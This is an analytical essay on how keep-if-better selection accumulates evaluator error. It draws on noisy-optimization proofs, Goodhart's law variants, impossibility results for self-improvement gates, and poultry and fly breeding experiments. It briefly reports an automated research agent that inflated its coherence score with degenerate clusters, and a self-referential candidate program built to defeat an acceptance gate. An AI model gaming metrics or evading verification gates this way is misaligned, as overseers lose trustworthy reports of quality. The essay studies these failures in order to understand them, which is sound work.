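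With stored scores, a low success rate may just mean that the incumbent got a lucky score. Above a normalized noise of about 0.47, no step size reaches a success rate of one fifth, so the rule keeps shrinking the steps. Smaller steps bring smaller real gains, which are even less likely to beat the stored score, so the success rate falls further and the rule shrinks the steps again. Arnold and Beyer show two typical runs in 40 dimensions. At a noise of 0.4, the search kept improving. At 0.8, the step size collapsed, and only two steps after step 500 brought a real gain in a run of 2,000 steps.

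A team of people could make the same mistake. If almost nothing has beaten the current version for months, they may conclude that bold changes don't work and limit themselves to small ones, which are even less likely to beat a lucky score. They could check whether the current version's score was lucky by measuring it again.

### Why ignoring noise can help

The bowl is smooth and its noise is normal, and the advantage of stored scores might depend on that. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr study a very different problem, LeadingOnes, which counts the ones before the first zero in a string of length n. In the simplest version of their model, a candidate differs from the incumbent in one random bit. With probability q, an evaluation scores the string as if one random bit were flipped. The candidate replaces the incumbent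 if its score is at least as high.

With stored scores, the expected number of proposals until the search finds the all-ones string and scores it correctly is at most

(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q))

Without noise this is n². If the evaluator misreads half of all strings, it is about 6n², a constant factor more. If the incumbent is instead remeasured at every step, the search takes polynomial time only if the noise rate is at most of order (log n)/n². Ignoring the constant factor, that is a few misreadings per million evaluations for n = 1,000.

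The proof follows whether the incumbent's stored score is correct, too high or too low.

1. Start with a correct stored score. For it to become too high, the evaluator must misread one particular zero of the new candidate as a one, which has a probability of at most q/n. For it to become too low, the change must turn the first zero into a one (probability 1/n), and the evaluator must then misread the improved string (probability q).
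2. If the stored score is too high, exactly one zero lies in the part of the string that the evaluator took to be all ones. A candidate that turns this zero into a one really deserves the stored score. This happens and the evaluator reads the string correctly with probability (1 − q)/n. A score that is too low gets corrected at least as easily.
3. Wrong scores therefore appear with a probability of at most 2q/n per step and last at most n/(1 − q) steps on average. The two factors of n cancel, so each step that begins with a correct score costs at most (1 + q)/(1 − q) steps on average, including the time spent on errors.
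4. From a correct score, the search makes real progress with a probability of at least (1 − q)/n. It needs at most n such advances, and multiplying these figures gives the main term of the bound.

Repairing an error is about as hard as making one. A current version with too high a score is usually one small change away from a version whose true quality matches that score.

Remeasuring allows a different error, in which the evaluator misreads the incumbent as worse than it is and a damaged candidate takes its place. When about half the string is correct, a random change damages the correct part about half the time, and a misreading of the incumbent is about as likely to hit that part. Each such accident can cost a number of correct bits proportional to n, so the expected loss per step is roughly proportional to qn. Real progress is about 2/n per step. The two are equal when q is of order 1/n²,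 which roughly explains why the remeasuring search tolerates so little noise. (The logarithm comes from allowing any polynomial running time.)

Antipov and Doerr also prove a quadratic bound for noise and changes that can affect several bits at once, if the noise is weak enough relative to the changes. The proof covers up to about 0.39 misread bits per evaluation, but the search also performed well in experiments with more noise. With an average of one misread bit per evaluation, the search with stored scores found the optimum within 100n² proposals in every run but one. In that run, with n = 256, the evaluator had misread three zeros in the same string. Repairing all of them took a rare combination of events, and the search finished after about 9.1 million proposals, 1.4 times the limit. When the search remeasured instead, at the same noise level and with n = 512, the best strings it found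 averaged less than a tenth of the full score.

Antipov and Doerr present their analysis as the first of its kind for a noisy problem with a single objective, but Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, had already proved a similar contrast for OneMax, which counts all the ones in a string. The search takes polynomial time with stored scores even if the evaluator misreads a bit in nearly every evaluation, whereas with remeasuring it does so only if the noise rate is at most of order (log n)/n.

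Qian and colleagues then added a threshold to the search that remeasures the incumbent. If a candidate must score at least one point more than the incumbent, the search tolerates misreadings in at least 18% of evaluations. If it must score at least two points more, the search tolerates nearly any rate of misreadings, as it does with stored scores. The similar effect of an explicit threshold supports the idea that stored scores help by making the incumbent harder to replace.

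All these proofs depend on errors small enough for real improvements to make up for them. On OneMax, a misread bit changes the score by only one point. With normal errors and versions that are all equally good, no candidate's true quality matches the inflated stored score, so only a candidate with a larger error in its favor can replace the current version.

### When some versions are noisier than others

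Stored scores also favor noisier versions when the noise differs between versions. Suppose the high street takes 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the canal road takes 32 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. After 20 drives on each, the expected best time is about 28 minutes for the high street and 23 for the canal road. A commuter who goes by the best recorded time will choose the canal road, which is slower on average and less predictable. More drives widen the gap, because the best time on the noisier road falls faster.

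Ant colony optimization, a search method modeled on how ants find food, can fail in this way. The algorithm builds paths at random, stores the best one so far, and makes the connections on that path more likely in later attempts. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann, 2018) describes a proof that the algorithm can take exponential time to find even a good approximation of the shortest path when random delays affect each connection independently. The search favors risky paths because it keeps the recorded time of a lucky trip.

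In *Ants easily solve stochastic shortest path problems*, Doerr, Hota and Kötzing (2012) changed the algorithm slightly and proved that, under mild conditions, it efficiently finds the paths with the shortest expected length. Roostapour and colleagues explain that the changed algorithm remeasures the best path so far whenever a new one competes with it. The two results have slightly different targets, since the first compares path lengths without delays and the second includes average delays. Still, remeasuring lets the search succeed here, although it makes the search fail on LeadingOnes.

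The results are compatible because the main danger differs between the two settings. On LeadingOnes, one bad reading can displace a good incumbent, and stored scores prevent this. With random delays, a bad but variable path can keep its place because of one good reading. A team should therefore check whether some versions have much more variable scores than others before choosing a method.

### The reused test set

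The incumbent can keep its old score even if operators remeasure it for every comparison. Suppose a program always gives the same answers to the same 400 test questions. If scoring is also deterministic, rerunning the test returns the same score. When the test set is reused, any advantage the incumbent has because the questions happen to suit it carries over to the next comparison, and the measured gains add up to the last score minus the first.

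If the program's answers vary from run to run, repeating the test averages out that variation, but only new questions can remove the luck that comes from the choice of questions.

The scores of similar versions share errors, which is the main difference from the model above. Suppose every version would get 80% of all possible questions right. The score on 400 questions then has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the difference between two unrelated versions has a standard deviation of 2.8. If both versions are scored on the same questions and the candidate is a small edit that affects only 20 of them, the other 380 cancel out, and the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.6 points.

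But the candidate also keeps the incumbent's luck on the 380 questions the edit doesn't affect. If the incumbent's score is 5 points too high, an unrelated candidate of equal quality would need an error of more than 5 points to win. The edited candidate starts only about a quarter of a point, or one question, behind, so a little luck on the 20 affected questions is enough. The incumbent's inflated score therefore loses most of its protective effect, and small lucky gains can accumulate.

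Suppose each edit affects 20 questions at random, and the candidate has an 80% chance of getting each of them right, whatever the incumbent answered. By a rough calculation, after 100 such edits the chain has accepted about 20 and scores about 90%, although every version's true accuracy is still 80%. With 100 unrelated candidates, it would have accepted about 4 and reached about 85%. So when the candidate and incumbent share errors, each comparison is more precise, but the final score can be more misleading.

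The score on the test set never goes down, so the real loss still can't exceed the growth in overvaluation. This limit is much looser, though, because the overvaluation here can grow until every answer on the test is right. Testing the final version on new questions would show its true value, apart from sampling error.

### When a mistaken acceptance helps

So far every accepted harmful change has counted as a loss. That is right if a change has no effect on later proposals, but accepting a worse version sometimes leads to a better one later. A version is at a local peak if every small change makes it worse, even though a very different version would be better. A keep-if-better rule with perfect evaluation never leaves such a peak.

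Knudsen and Levinthal (2007), in *Two Faces of Search*, added imperfect evaluation to the study of how organizations search. They note that models of learning had long included the need to construct alternatives but had largely left out people's errors in judging them. Their model compares organizations that combine imperfect evaluators in different ways.

A small example shows how comparison errors could help a chain move from a low peak to a higher one. Suppose peak A is worth 0, peak B is worth 3, and the only route between them crosses a valley worth −1, all in noise units. From either peak the only proposal is the valley, and from the valley the two peaks are equally likely proposals. A chain of fresh comparisons at A mistakenly accepts the valley 16% of the time, and it reaches B after about 14 proposals on average. At B it accepts the valley only about once in 30,000 proposals, because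 the drop is 4 units instead of 1.

If B is worth only 0.5, the chain keeps moving between the peaks. In the long run it spends about 66% of its time at B, 25% at A and 9% in the valley. Its average value is about 0.23, which is better than staying at A but less than half of B's value. A team could do better by letting the search keep moving and separately saving a copy of the best version, provided the team can measure well enough to identify it.

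Stored scores largely rule out this kind of escape. If the version at A is overvalued by 2.5 score units, the chain accepts the valley about once in 20,000 proposals instead of once in six. Storing the score stops the chain from declining, but it also keeps the chain on a low peak. Baumann and Martignoni (2011) simulate firms with a bias for or against new options. A stored lucky score amounts to a bias against new options, even if nobody in the firm prefers the status quo.

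Noise can sometimes help even with stored scores. Qian and colleagues examined a deceptive problem in which strings with more zeros score better, except that the all-ones string scores best. Each apparent improvement leads away from the goal, so an error that blocks one is useful. They prove that, within certain limits, additive or multiplicative noise in the score makes this problem easier, and they measured shorter search times for strings of three to five bits. But the problem is nearly hopeless even without noise, since the expected search time for a string of n bits grows like nⁿ.

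They prove that any noise makes the search harder on OneMax, where every real improvement leads toward the goal. They also tested five-bit strings on a family of problems between these extremes, in which the search must cross a gap of adjustable width to reach the best string. Noise did less harm as the gap widened, and for wide gaps it made little difference or even shortened the search.

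## When the evaluator's errors are systematic and inherited

The evaluator's errors so far have been random and change with each measurement. Suppose instead that the commuter times her drive with the car's trip timer, which stops whenever the car stands still. She swaps a 10-minute stretch of open road for one with 7 minutes of driving and 5 minutes at traffic lights. The timer shows a gain of 3 minutes, although the drive now takes 2 minutes longer. If she repeats the comparison on a hundred mornings, the road with the lights will still look faster on average.

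This error is a bias tied to the route, and later routes inherit it. When she changes a different stretch next month, the new route still has the old lights, and the timer still leaves out the 5 minutes of waiting. Luck on a reused test set also passes from an incumbent to its successors. Testing on new questions removes that luck, but timing the route on new mornings doesn't remove the timer's bias.

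*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports an error of this kind from an automated research agent building a hierarchy of clusters. The agent found that it could always raise its coherence score by making the clusters finer. At the deep levels the clusters shrank to single items, and the hierarchy became unusable. Repeated measurement would not correct this error, because a cluster of one item is always perfectly coherent. The engineers restricted the number of levels and added a usability metric, but none of 15 runs, totaling more than 150 iterations, met all three usability criteria at once.

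### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. People have since applied Goodhart's law to almost any measure that fails once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

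Regressional Goodhart is the effect described in the earlier sections, where selecting for a score also selects for error unrelated to quality. It applies to every chain with an imperfect evaluator. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the blog post that introduced the four variants, lists the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as examples. The error doesn't have to be random noise. Height is correlated with basketball skill, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player at the time, who was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and measuring everyone's height again wouldn't change that.

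Garrabrant calls this the most benign variant because the option with the highest score is still the best bet. That holds when the options are similar, but not always when one is the incumbent, as with Rasmusen's managers. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't feel like something the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection seems fair, because when the errors are unrelated to quality, the score becomes too high but still carries some information, so its relationship to quality doesn't really collapse.

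In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks quality only over the ordinary range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Small accepted changes can add up to take a keep-if-better chain outside the ordinary range, even if no single step is extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as an important case, since each generation starts from the survivors of the last. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behavior can change sharply with little warning. A chain's good early record is therefore weak evidence that its later steps improve quality.

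Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score without improving quality, as when a teacher changes the grades instead of teaching. A keep-if-better rule only selects among candidates, and Garrabrant argues that choosing between algorithms by their test results creates no causal problem, because the choice doesn't affect how well they perform. In a chain of such comparisons, causal Goodhart has to come from the proposals, for example when a proposer knows how the scoring works and edits to suit it.

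Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a case from French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A chain runs this risk if its proposers gain from having their changes accepted. Random mutations have no goals, so a chain that uses them avoids this risk, but it is still fully exposed to regressional and extremal Goodhart.

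### A two-part model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates when inherited bias only inflates the score and when it lowers true value.

A version's exploitable score is the repeatable part of its overvaluation. Each proposal changes the true value by u and the exploitable score by g. For now there is no random noise, so the evaluator's score changes by u + g, and the candidate replaces the incumbent if this sum is positive. Both u and g are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations s_u and s_g, and correlation ρ. If ρ is negative, changes that raise the exploitable score tend to lower the true value.

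Let σ be the standard deviation of the change in score:

σ² = s_u² + s_g² + 2ρs_u s_g

Half of all proposals pass, and the score rises by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per proposal. Because u and u + g are jointly normal, each point of score comes with an average of s_u(s_u + ρs_g)/σ² points of true value. Multiplying the two gives

drift = s_u(s_u + ρs_g) / (σ√(2π))

True value therefore falls on average when s_u + ρs_g is negative. This requires s_g to be larger than s_u, since ρ can't go below −1.

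If s_u = 1, s_g = 2 and ρ = −0.7, then σ² = 1 + 4 − 2.8 = 2.2, so σ is about 1.48, and s_u + ρs_g = −0.4. Over 100 proposals, the score rises by about 59 points on average while true value falls by about 11, so the exploitable score rises by about 70. The change in true value has a standard deviation of about 7 points across chains, so roughly 6% of chains would end with a higher true value than they began with.

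| Correlation ρ | Score after 100 proposals | True value after 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +106 | +30 |
| 0 | +89 | +18 |
| −0.5 | +69 | 0 |
| −0.7 | +59 | −11 |
| −0.9 | +47 | −27 |

With no exploitable score, both would rise by 40. An unrelated bias (ρ = 0) slows real progress by more than half but doesn't reverse it. A team that saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer the chain in the first row to the one in the fourth unless it knew how large a rise to expect.

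El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In the table, the weak form corresponds to a correlation of −0.5 and the strong form to anything lower. They prove that, in their setting, the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between goal and measure, with long tails favoring harm. Tails matter less to a rule that accepts any positive measured gain. If u averages zero and g is independent of it, the value of g required to pass is always lower for a helpful change than for a harmful one, so the drift can't be negative, whatever the tails.

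The drift can be negative without any correlation if proposals are harmful on average. If e describes inherited bias instead of noise in the earlier example (μ = −0.5, s = 1, e = 3), the chain still gains 103 points of score and loses 9 of true value. Remeasuring the first and last versions side by side no longer exposes the loss, because that comparison would also show a gain of about 103 points.

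### Where a negative correlation comes from

When exploiting the evaluator causes harm, the reason is often that it diverts limited resources from things the evaluator doesn't measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which true value depends on several features and the proxy on only some of them. Increasing any feature uses more of a fixed supply of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that as the proxy approaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. One of Neth's examples is a department that measures research by counting publications. The count and the research improve together at first, but when time runs short, the department floods journals with variations of the same paper.

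In Neth's numerical example, the true value is happiness x plus beauty y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, the proxy's maximum lies at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, so the total drops from 6 to 4.25. Happiness can first rise to about 3.58 on the unused part of the budget, with no loss of beauty. Beauty then falls by 1.5 units per unit of happiness gained, a rate that rises to 4 when happiness reaches 4 and to 19 at the proxy's maximum. So the correlation in the two-part model can be harmless while the budget has slack and turn negative once the chain has used it up.

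Neth also notes that the theorem describes only the long run and that a lower bound on the neglected feature can prevent a net loss. Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, the same process ends at 4.25, slightly above the initial 4. Breeders encountered a harmful version of the trade-off when they selected hens for egg yield, and OpenAI may have encountered one in a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Why a larger sample does not help

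The next case adds random noise with standard deviation e to each comparison and keeps ρ at −0.7. Each comparison is run afresh. A larger sample reduces e but does not change u or g.

| Noise e | Noise-free score after 100 proposals | True value after 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +9 | −1.6 |
| 3 | +26 | −5 |
| 1 | +49 | −9 |
| 0 | +59 | −11 |

Better measurement makes the decline faster. Reducing e from 3 to 1 nearly doubles the loss, because the chain selects more accurately for what the evaluator wrongly favors. When the errors were only random, less noise never lowered the drift.

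Repeated measurement also gives a misleading estimate of reliability. A team can normally estimate its noise by testing the same pair of versions twice and comparing the results. With e = 0 the results never differ, so reliability appears to be 1 and the shrinkage formula leaves every gain unchanged. The correct multiplier is −0.4/2.2, or about −0.18, so every point of measured gain should lower the team's estimate of true value by 0.18 points. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule, but the score can't supply the covariance that the rule needs here. To estimate it, the team has to measure true value in some other way on at least a sample of changes.

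A higher acceptance threshold fails for the same reason. If the chain accepts only gains of more than 3 points, it takes about 2 changes per 100 proposals instead of 50 and loses only 1.4 points in total, but each accepted change loses 0.65 points on average instead of 0.22. The best threshold is infinite, which means the chain should stop.

A limit on how wrong the score can be would help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the score is within ε of the true value for every available option, choosing the highest-scoring option loses at most 2ε compared with the best one. A similar argument applies to a keep-if-better chain. Its final true value is at least its final score minus ε, its final score is no lower than its first, and its first score is at least its first true value minus ε. So the chain's true value can't end more than 2ε below where it started, however many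 changes it accepts. The limit has to hold for every version the chain could reach, and the paper warns that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the options that optimization finds. In the two-part model, neither the exploitable score nor the loss has a limit.

### Whether a gate can accept exactly the improvements

One alternative would be an evaluator with no exploitable score. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automated gate could accept exactly those updates that really improve a program. A gate here is a computable procedure that always reaches a decision. It is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

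They prove that no gate is both, even for a very simple notion of quality. Let a program's true score be 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. Now consider a candidate that runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

1. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It is no better than the current program, so the gate isn't sound.
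2. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It is a real improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about computable functions, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Moser and colleagues extend the result to randomized gates that err at most a third of the time. The result also covers a procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Hiding the gate's code can stop a proposer from constructing the bad candidate, though the candidate still exists.

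A gate can trivially be sound by rejecting every update, or complete by accepting every update. A more useful compromise is to accept only updates that come with a checkable proof of improvement. This gate is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements.

The impossibility depends on programs that may run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees with a gate that runs each program for at most T steps, considers a fixed number of proposals, and gives each proposal a limited time to appear. The gate can then check every proposal and return one that improves on the current program whenever there is one. The contrary candidate no longer works because it has to run the whole gate, which takes more than T steps, so it times out. But the gate now guarantees improvement only in the bounded score, which counts what a program achieves within T steps.

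### A chain in which every accepted update is a loss

The difference between the bounded score and the true score is enough to make a chain of updates harmful. In Proposition 2, Moser and colleagues construct a chain in which every update raises the bounded score and lowers the true one.

In an example with ten tasks, a program's true score is the number it eventually gets right, and its bounded score is the number it gets right within T steps. The first program solves all ten but idles for T + 1 steps before each answer, so its bounded score is zero. Each update lets the program solve one slow task within T steps but makes it answer another slow task incorrectly.

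| Updates accepted | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The same construction works for any even number of tasks, and the chain always ends with half its starting true score. In the two-part model, every update has u = −1 and g = +2. The chain involves no noise, self-reference or adversary, and the gate works as designed.

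In the last row, the final program's bounded score equals its true score, so an auditor who checks only that program will find its score accurate. The error was in the first program, which the bounded score undervalued by ten points. The auditor can find the loss only by re-evaluating the first program with more time, because rerunning the ten tasks under the old limit would repeat the error. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a fixed time limit for speed and occasionally re-evaluating with a larger one.

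Proposition 2 is an existence proof. Moser and colleagues chose each program by hand, so the proof doesn't show how often a real proposer would offer such updates. A different proposer might offer only updates that speed up one task and leave the others alone. Under the same gate, the bounded score would then rise from 0 to 10 while the true score stayed at 10. The outcome depends on the mix of proposals, which the two-part model summarizes in s_u, s_g and ρ. We can get those values only from data on actual systems. The impossibility theorem has the same limitation. It rules out a gate that works for every conceivable candidate, but Moser and colleagues say explicitly that useful gates remain possible in restricted settings.

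### Whether keeping the better version is optimization

Goodhart's law is usually described in terms of optimizers, but on one view it also applies to a modest rule that has no target and considers one candidate at a time, because the law requires only selection pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant's model includes a true goal, but the selection in it is only a threshold on a proxy for that goal. Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) claims that any optimization at all drastically distorts small probabilities and errors. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* likewise holds that optimizing for a measure, "however weakly", makes missing the real target more likely.

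The two-part model supports much of this. Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which is based on how small a target a process hits among the possibilities. If the chain with ρ = −0.7 had accepted 50 changes at random, it would have reached a score gain of 59 about once in 100 million attempts. By this measure, the chain is a powerful optimizer of the score, although no step involved more than one comparison.

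"However weakly" goes too far, though, if missing the target means ending up worse off. With ρ = 0, the chain's score ends up far above its true value, but true value still rises by 18 points. With ρ = −0.7, even the weakest selection lowers true value on average. The direction in which the chain moves depends on the relation between u and g, while selection pressure determines how far it goes.

Garrabrant's example shows a difference between weak and strong search. The search draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the winner may be near either end, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 hardly matters. With a million, the winner is almost certainly near 1 for 0.499 and near 0 for 0.501. A keep-if-better chain that starts at 0.3 and tries only small steps ends near 0 in both cases. It is less sensitive to this change than the strong search, but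 its result is just as far from the middle.

Demski would divide the question differently, into selection and control. A selection process tries out options and gets feedback on each, and only the final result matters. A control process, such as a guided missile, follows a single path on which every choice counts. Demski treats local search as selection, and describes natural selection as far more powerful than a one-time filter because it repeats. Demski also admits to still being somewhat confused about the distinction, and a keep-if-better chain shows why it is hard to apply. A team that runs the chain in a laboratory can discard the last version if an independent check shows a loss, and lose only effort. But when a company runs the same chain on live customers, they use the versions along the way, which in the example would be on average about 5 points worse than the first.

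The opposing view is that local, slow and reversible acceptance is safer than strong search. Its best formal support comes from Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers. A quantilizer takes a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best. In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor assumes that the score doesn't overestimate true value by much on average over the ordinary actions. The top-scoring action may still be terrible, because a very rare action can have a huge error with little effect on the average. Taylor shows that some quantilizer gives the best guarantee if the errors are as unfavorable as this assumption allows. According to MIRI's *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015), a summary from the institute where Taylor worked, picking from the top tenth does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as picking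 an ordinary action.

In the two-part model, half of the proposals pass, so each accepted change is a random draw from the top half, and its expected harm is at most twice that of an unselected proposal. Counting gains as zero, an accepted change does 0.51 points of harm on average, compared with 0.40 for a proposal picked at random. The chain still loses 11 points because this limit applies to each step separately, and the chain has 50 steps. For damage that depends on how the changes combine, the factor of two compounds and exceeds a quadrillion after 50 steps. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A chain has the further problem that its proposals are variations on the current version, so the range of ordinary options shifts as that version changes.

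Strong search does no worse than the chain of local steps in this model. Choosing once among 100 variants of the first version gains 3.7 points of score and loses 0.7 of true value, much less than the chain loses with the same number of proposals. Both lose 0.18 points of true value per point of score gained. Local steps are safer where that loss rate rises steeply far from the start, as in extremal Goodhart, and the chain stops before it gets there.

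The slow pace of the loss helps only if someone uses the time to measure true value independently, and the loss is hard to detect early. After 10 proposals, the expected loss is about 1 point, and nearly a third of chains are still ahead of where they started.

The chain also can't undo such errors without outside help. Suppose it has accepted a change with u = −1 and g = +2. Undoing the change would raise true value by 1 point but lower the score by 1 point, so the rule would reject the reversal every time. If the change had been accepted because of random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, a fresh comparison would approve the reversal 84% of the time.

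## Evidence from breeding and population genetics

Natural selection is the oldest process that keeps whatever does better, and biologists have studied it in detail. Inherited traits become more common when the individuals that carry them leave more offspring than others. Nobody has to compare all possible animals or define the best one. Breeders use the same process but choose the parents by a score, so their results are the closest match to the model of noisy comparisons.

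### The breeder's equation

Suppose the hens in a flock lay 200 eggs a year on average, and a breeder raises the next generation only from hens that average 240. (Assume that the cocks come from equally good stock.) The parents' lead over the flock, here 40 eggs, is the selection differential S. The daughters' lead over the old flock average is the response R. The breeder's equation, which *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of oaks, credits to Lush, connects the two:

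R = h²S

The heritability h² is the share of the variance in a trait that comes from additive genetic differences, the ones that parents pass on reliably. With a heritability of 0.25, the daughters should average 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 210 eggs. The other 30 eggs of the parents' 40-egg advantage came from things their daughters don't inherit, such as good health that year or a combination of genes that reproduction breaks up.

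This is regression to the mean, repeated every generation. A hen's heritable merit corresponds to the true value, the rest of her record to error, and heritability to reliability. The shrinkage formula gives the parents an expected merit of 210. The daughters inherit that merit, but their records contain new error, and the breeder then selects among them.

In breeding, unlike in many keep-if-better chains, the average proposal is neutral (μ = 0), because without selection the daughters would be about as good as the old flock. Errors in the egg records therefore slow progress but don't reverse it.

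The equation also applies when nobody chooses the parents. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* describes red deer in which females that gave birth earlier in the year had more offspring over their lives. The selection differential was −1.37 days and the heritability was 0.17, so the equation predicts that births will move about a quarter of a day earlier per generation. Over the 45 years of the study, the predicted change is only about a day and a half.

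### A long experiment with flies

Researchers estimate heritability from a selection experiment by plotting the total response against the sum of the selection differentials over the generations. The slope is the realized heritability, as *Artificial selection reveals complex genetic architecture of shoot branching* explains. Because this number is calculated from the observed response, it can't test the breeder's equation on the same generations, but it can be used to predict the response in later ones.

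*Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* reports a 35-generation experiment. The researchers bred some lines of fruit flies for resistance to alcohol and others for sensitivity, and measured how long the flies withstood alcohol vapor. After 25 generations, the resistant lines lasted 17.6 and 19.3 minutes, the sensitive lines 2.9 and 2.7 minutes, and two unselected lines 7.4 and 8.8 minutes.

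The realized heritability over this period was 0.081 in one pair of lines and 0.069 in the other. The offspring kept about one minute of every 13 minutes of advantage in the selected parents. The lines moved nearly 16 minutes apart despite this very low reliability.

At that rate, ten more generations of equally strong selection would have added about 6 minutes. Instead there was almost no response, and the realized heritability from generation 25 to 35 was −0.056 ± 0.036. Selection often stops working because it uses up the heritable differences. The flies may still differ in how long they last, but if none of the difference is heritable, h² is zero and so is the predicted response. In the abstract model, by contrast, progress plateaus because harmful changes cancel out helpful ones. The breeder's equation is reliable for a few generations at a time if h² is re-estimated regularly.

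### Hens in shared cages

Breeders have long known how to deal with luck in a single animal's record. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes an index by Lush that gives more weight to the family's average when heritability is low, because averaging evens out luck. Averaging doesn't help, however, if the record measures the wrong thing.

Hens in a shared cage compete for food and space, and peck each other, sometimes to death. Suppose an inherited tendency to bully raises a hen's own egg count by 5 and lowers that of each of her eight cage mates by 2. A breeder who selects the best individual layers will favor bullies, because a hen's own count includes the eggs she gains but not the eggs her cage mates lose. Once all nine hens are bullies, each gains 5 eggs from her own behavior and loses 16 to the others, so the cage produces 99 fewer eggs.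 Geneticists call the effect on a hen's own count direct and the effect on her cage mates associative, or social.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected whole cages instead. Starting in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, Muir housed each sire's family together in a multiple-bird cage and selected or rejected the family as a group, so a bully's extra eggs counted together with her sisters' losses. Muir also kept an unselected control line in single-bird cages.

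| Selected line, per year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. By the sixth, mortality in the shared cages was about the same as among unselected hens living alone (9.1%). Muir suggested that this breeding may have made beak trimming unnecessary.

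Most of the extra eggs came from hens surviving longer. Multiplying days survived by the laying rate nearly reproduces the egg totals in the table. Each hen would have laid about 181 eggs if only survival had improved, and about 115 if only the laying rate had improved.

A decrease in harmful competition is a natural explanation for the large drop in deaths. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* takes the speed of the change as a sign that hens differ substantially in their inherited effects on each other's mortality. But selecting on family averages would also have made the choice of parents more reliable, even if the hens had not affected each other at all. Because the unselected hens lived alone, the comparison doesn't show whether an unselected line in shared cages would also have improved over those years, for example through better management.

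In a companion paper on behavior, Craig and Muir (1996) used a design without this second problem. They kept birds from the selected line, its unselected control and a commercial strain in both single cages and cages of 12, all with intact beaks.

Muir did not breed a parallel line for individual yield, so the experiment shows how well selecting whole cages can work but not how much harm selecting individual birds would have done. Experiments on other species compare the two methods directly. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes Wade's experiment, which selected flour beetles for larger or smaller populations. Selecting groups worked in both directions, while selecting individuals did not. In an experiment by Goodnight, leaf area in the small plant *Arabidopsis* also responded only to group selection.

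Wade put the beetle groups together at random, so the advantage of group selection can't come from averaging over relatives. This makes social effects a more plausible explanation for the hens as well. Competition probably explains most of the drop in deaths, but there is weaker evidence that it explains the laying rate, which kept rising by 4% per generation after most of the gain in survival had occurred.

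Natural populations rarely get this kind of correction. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, selection between groups works best when the groups are small, consist of close relatives, exchange few migrants and die out as a whole. Most biologists think these conditions are rare in nature, though this is still debated. Muir could impose them by deciding which families shared a cage and which bred.

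### Harmful mutations that spread by chance

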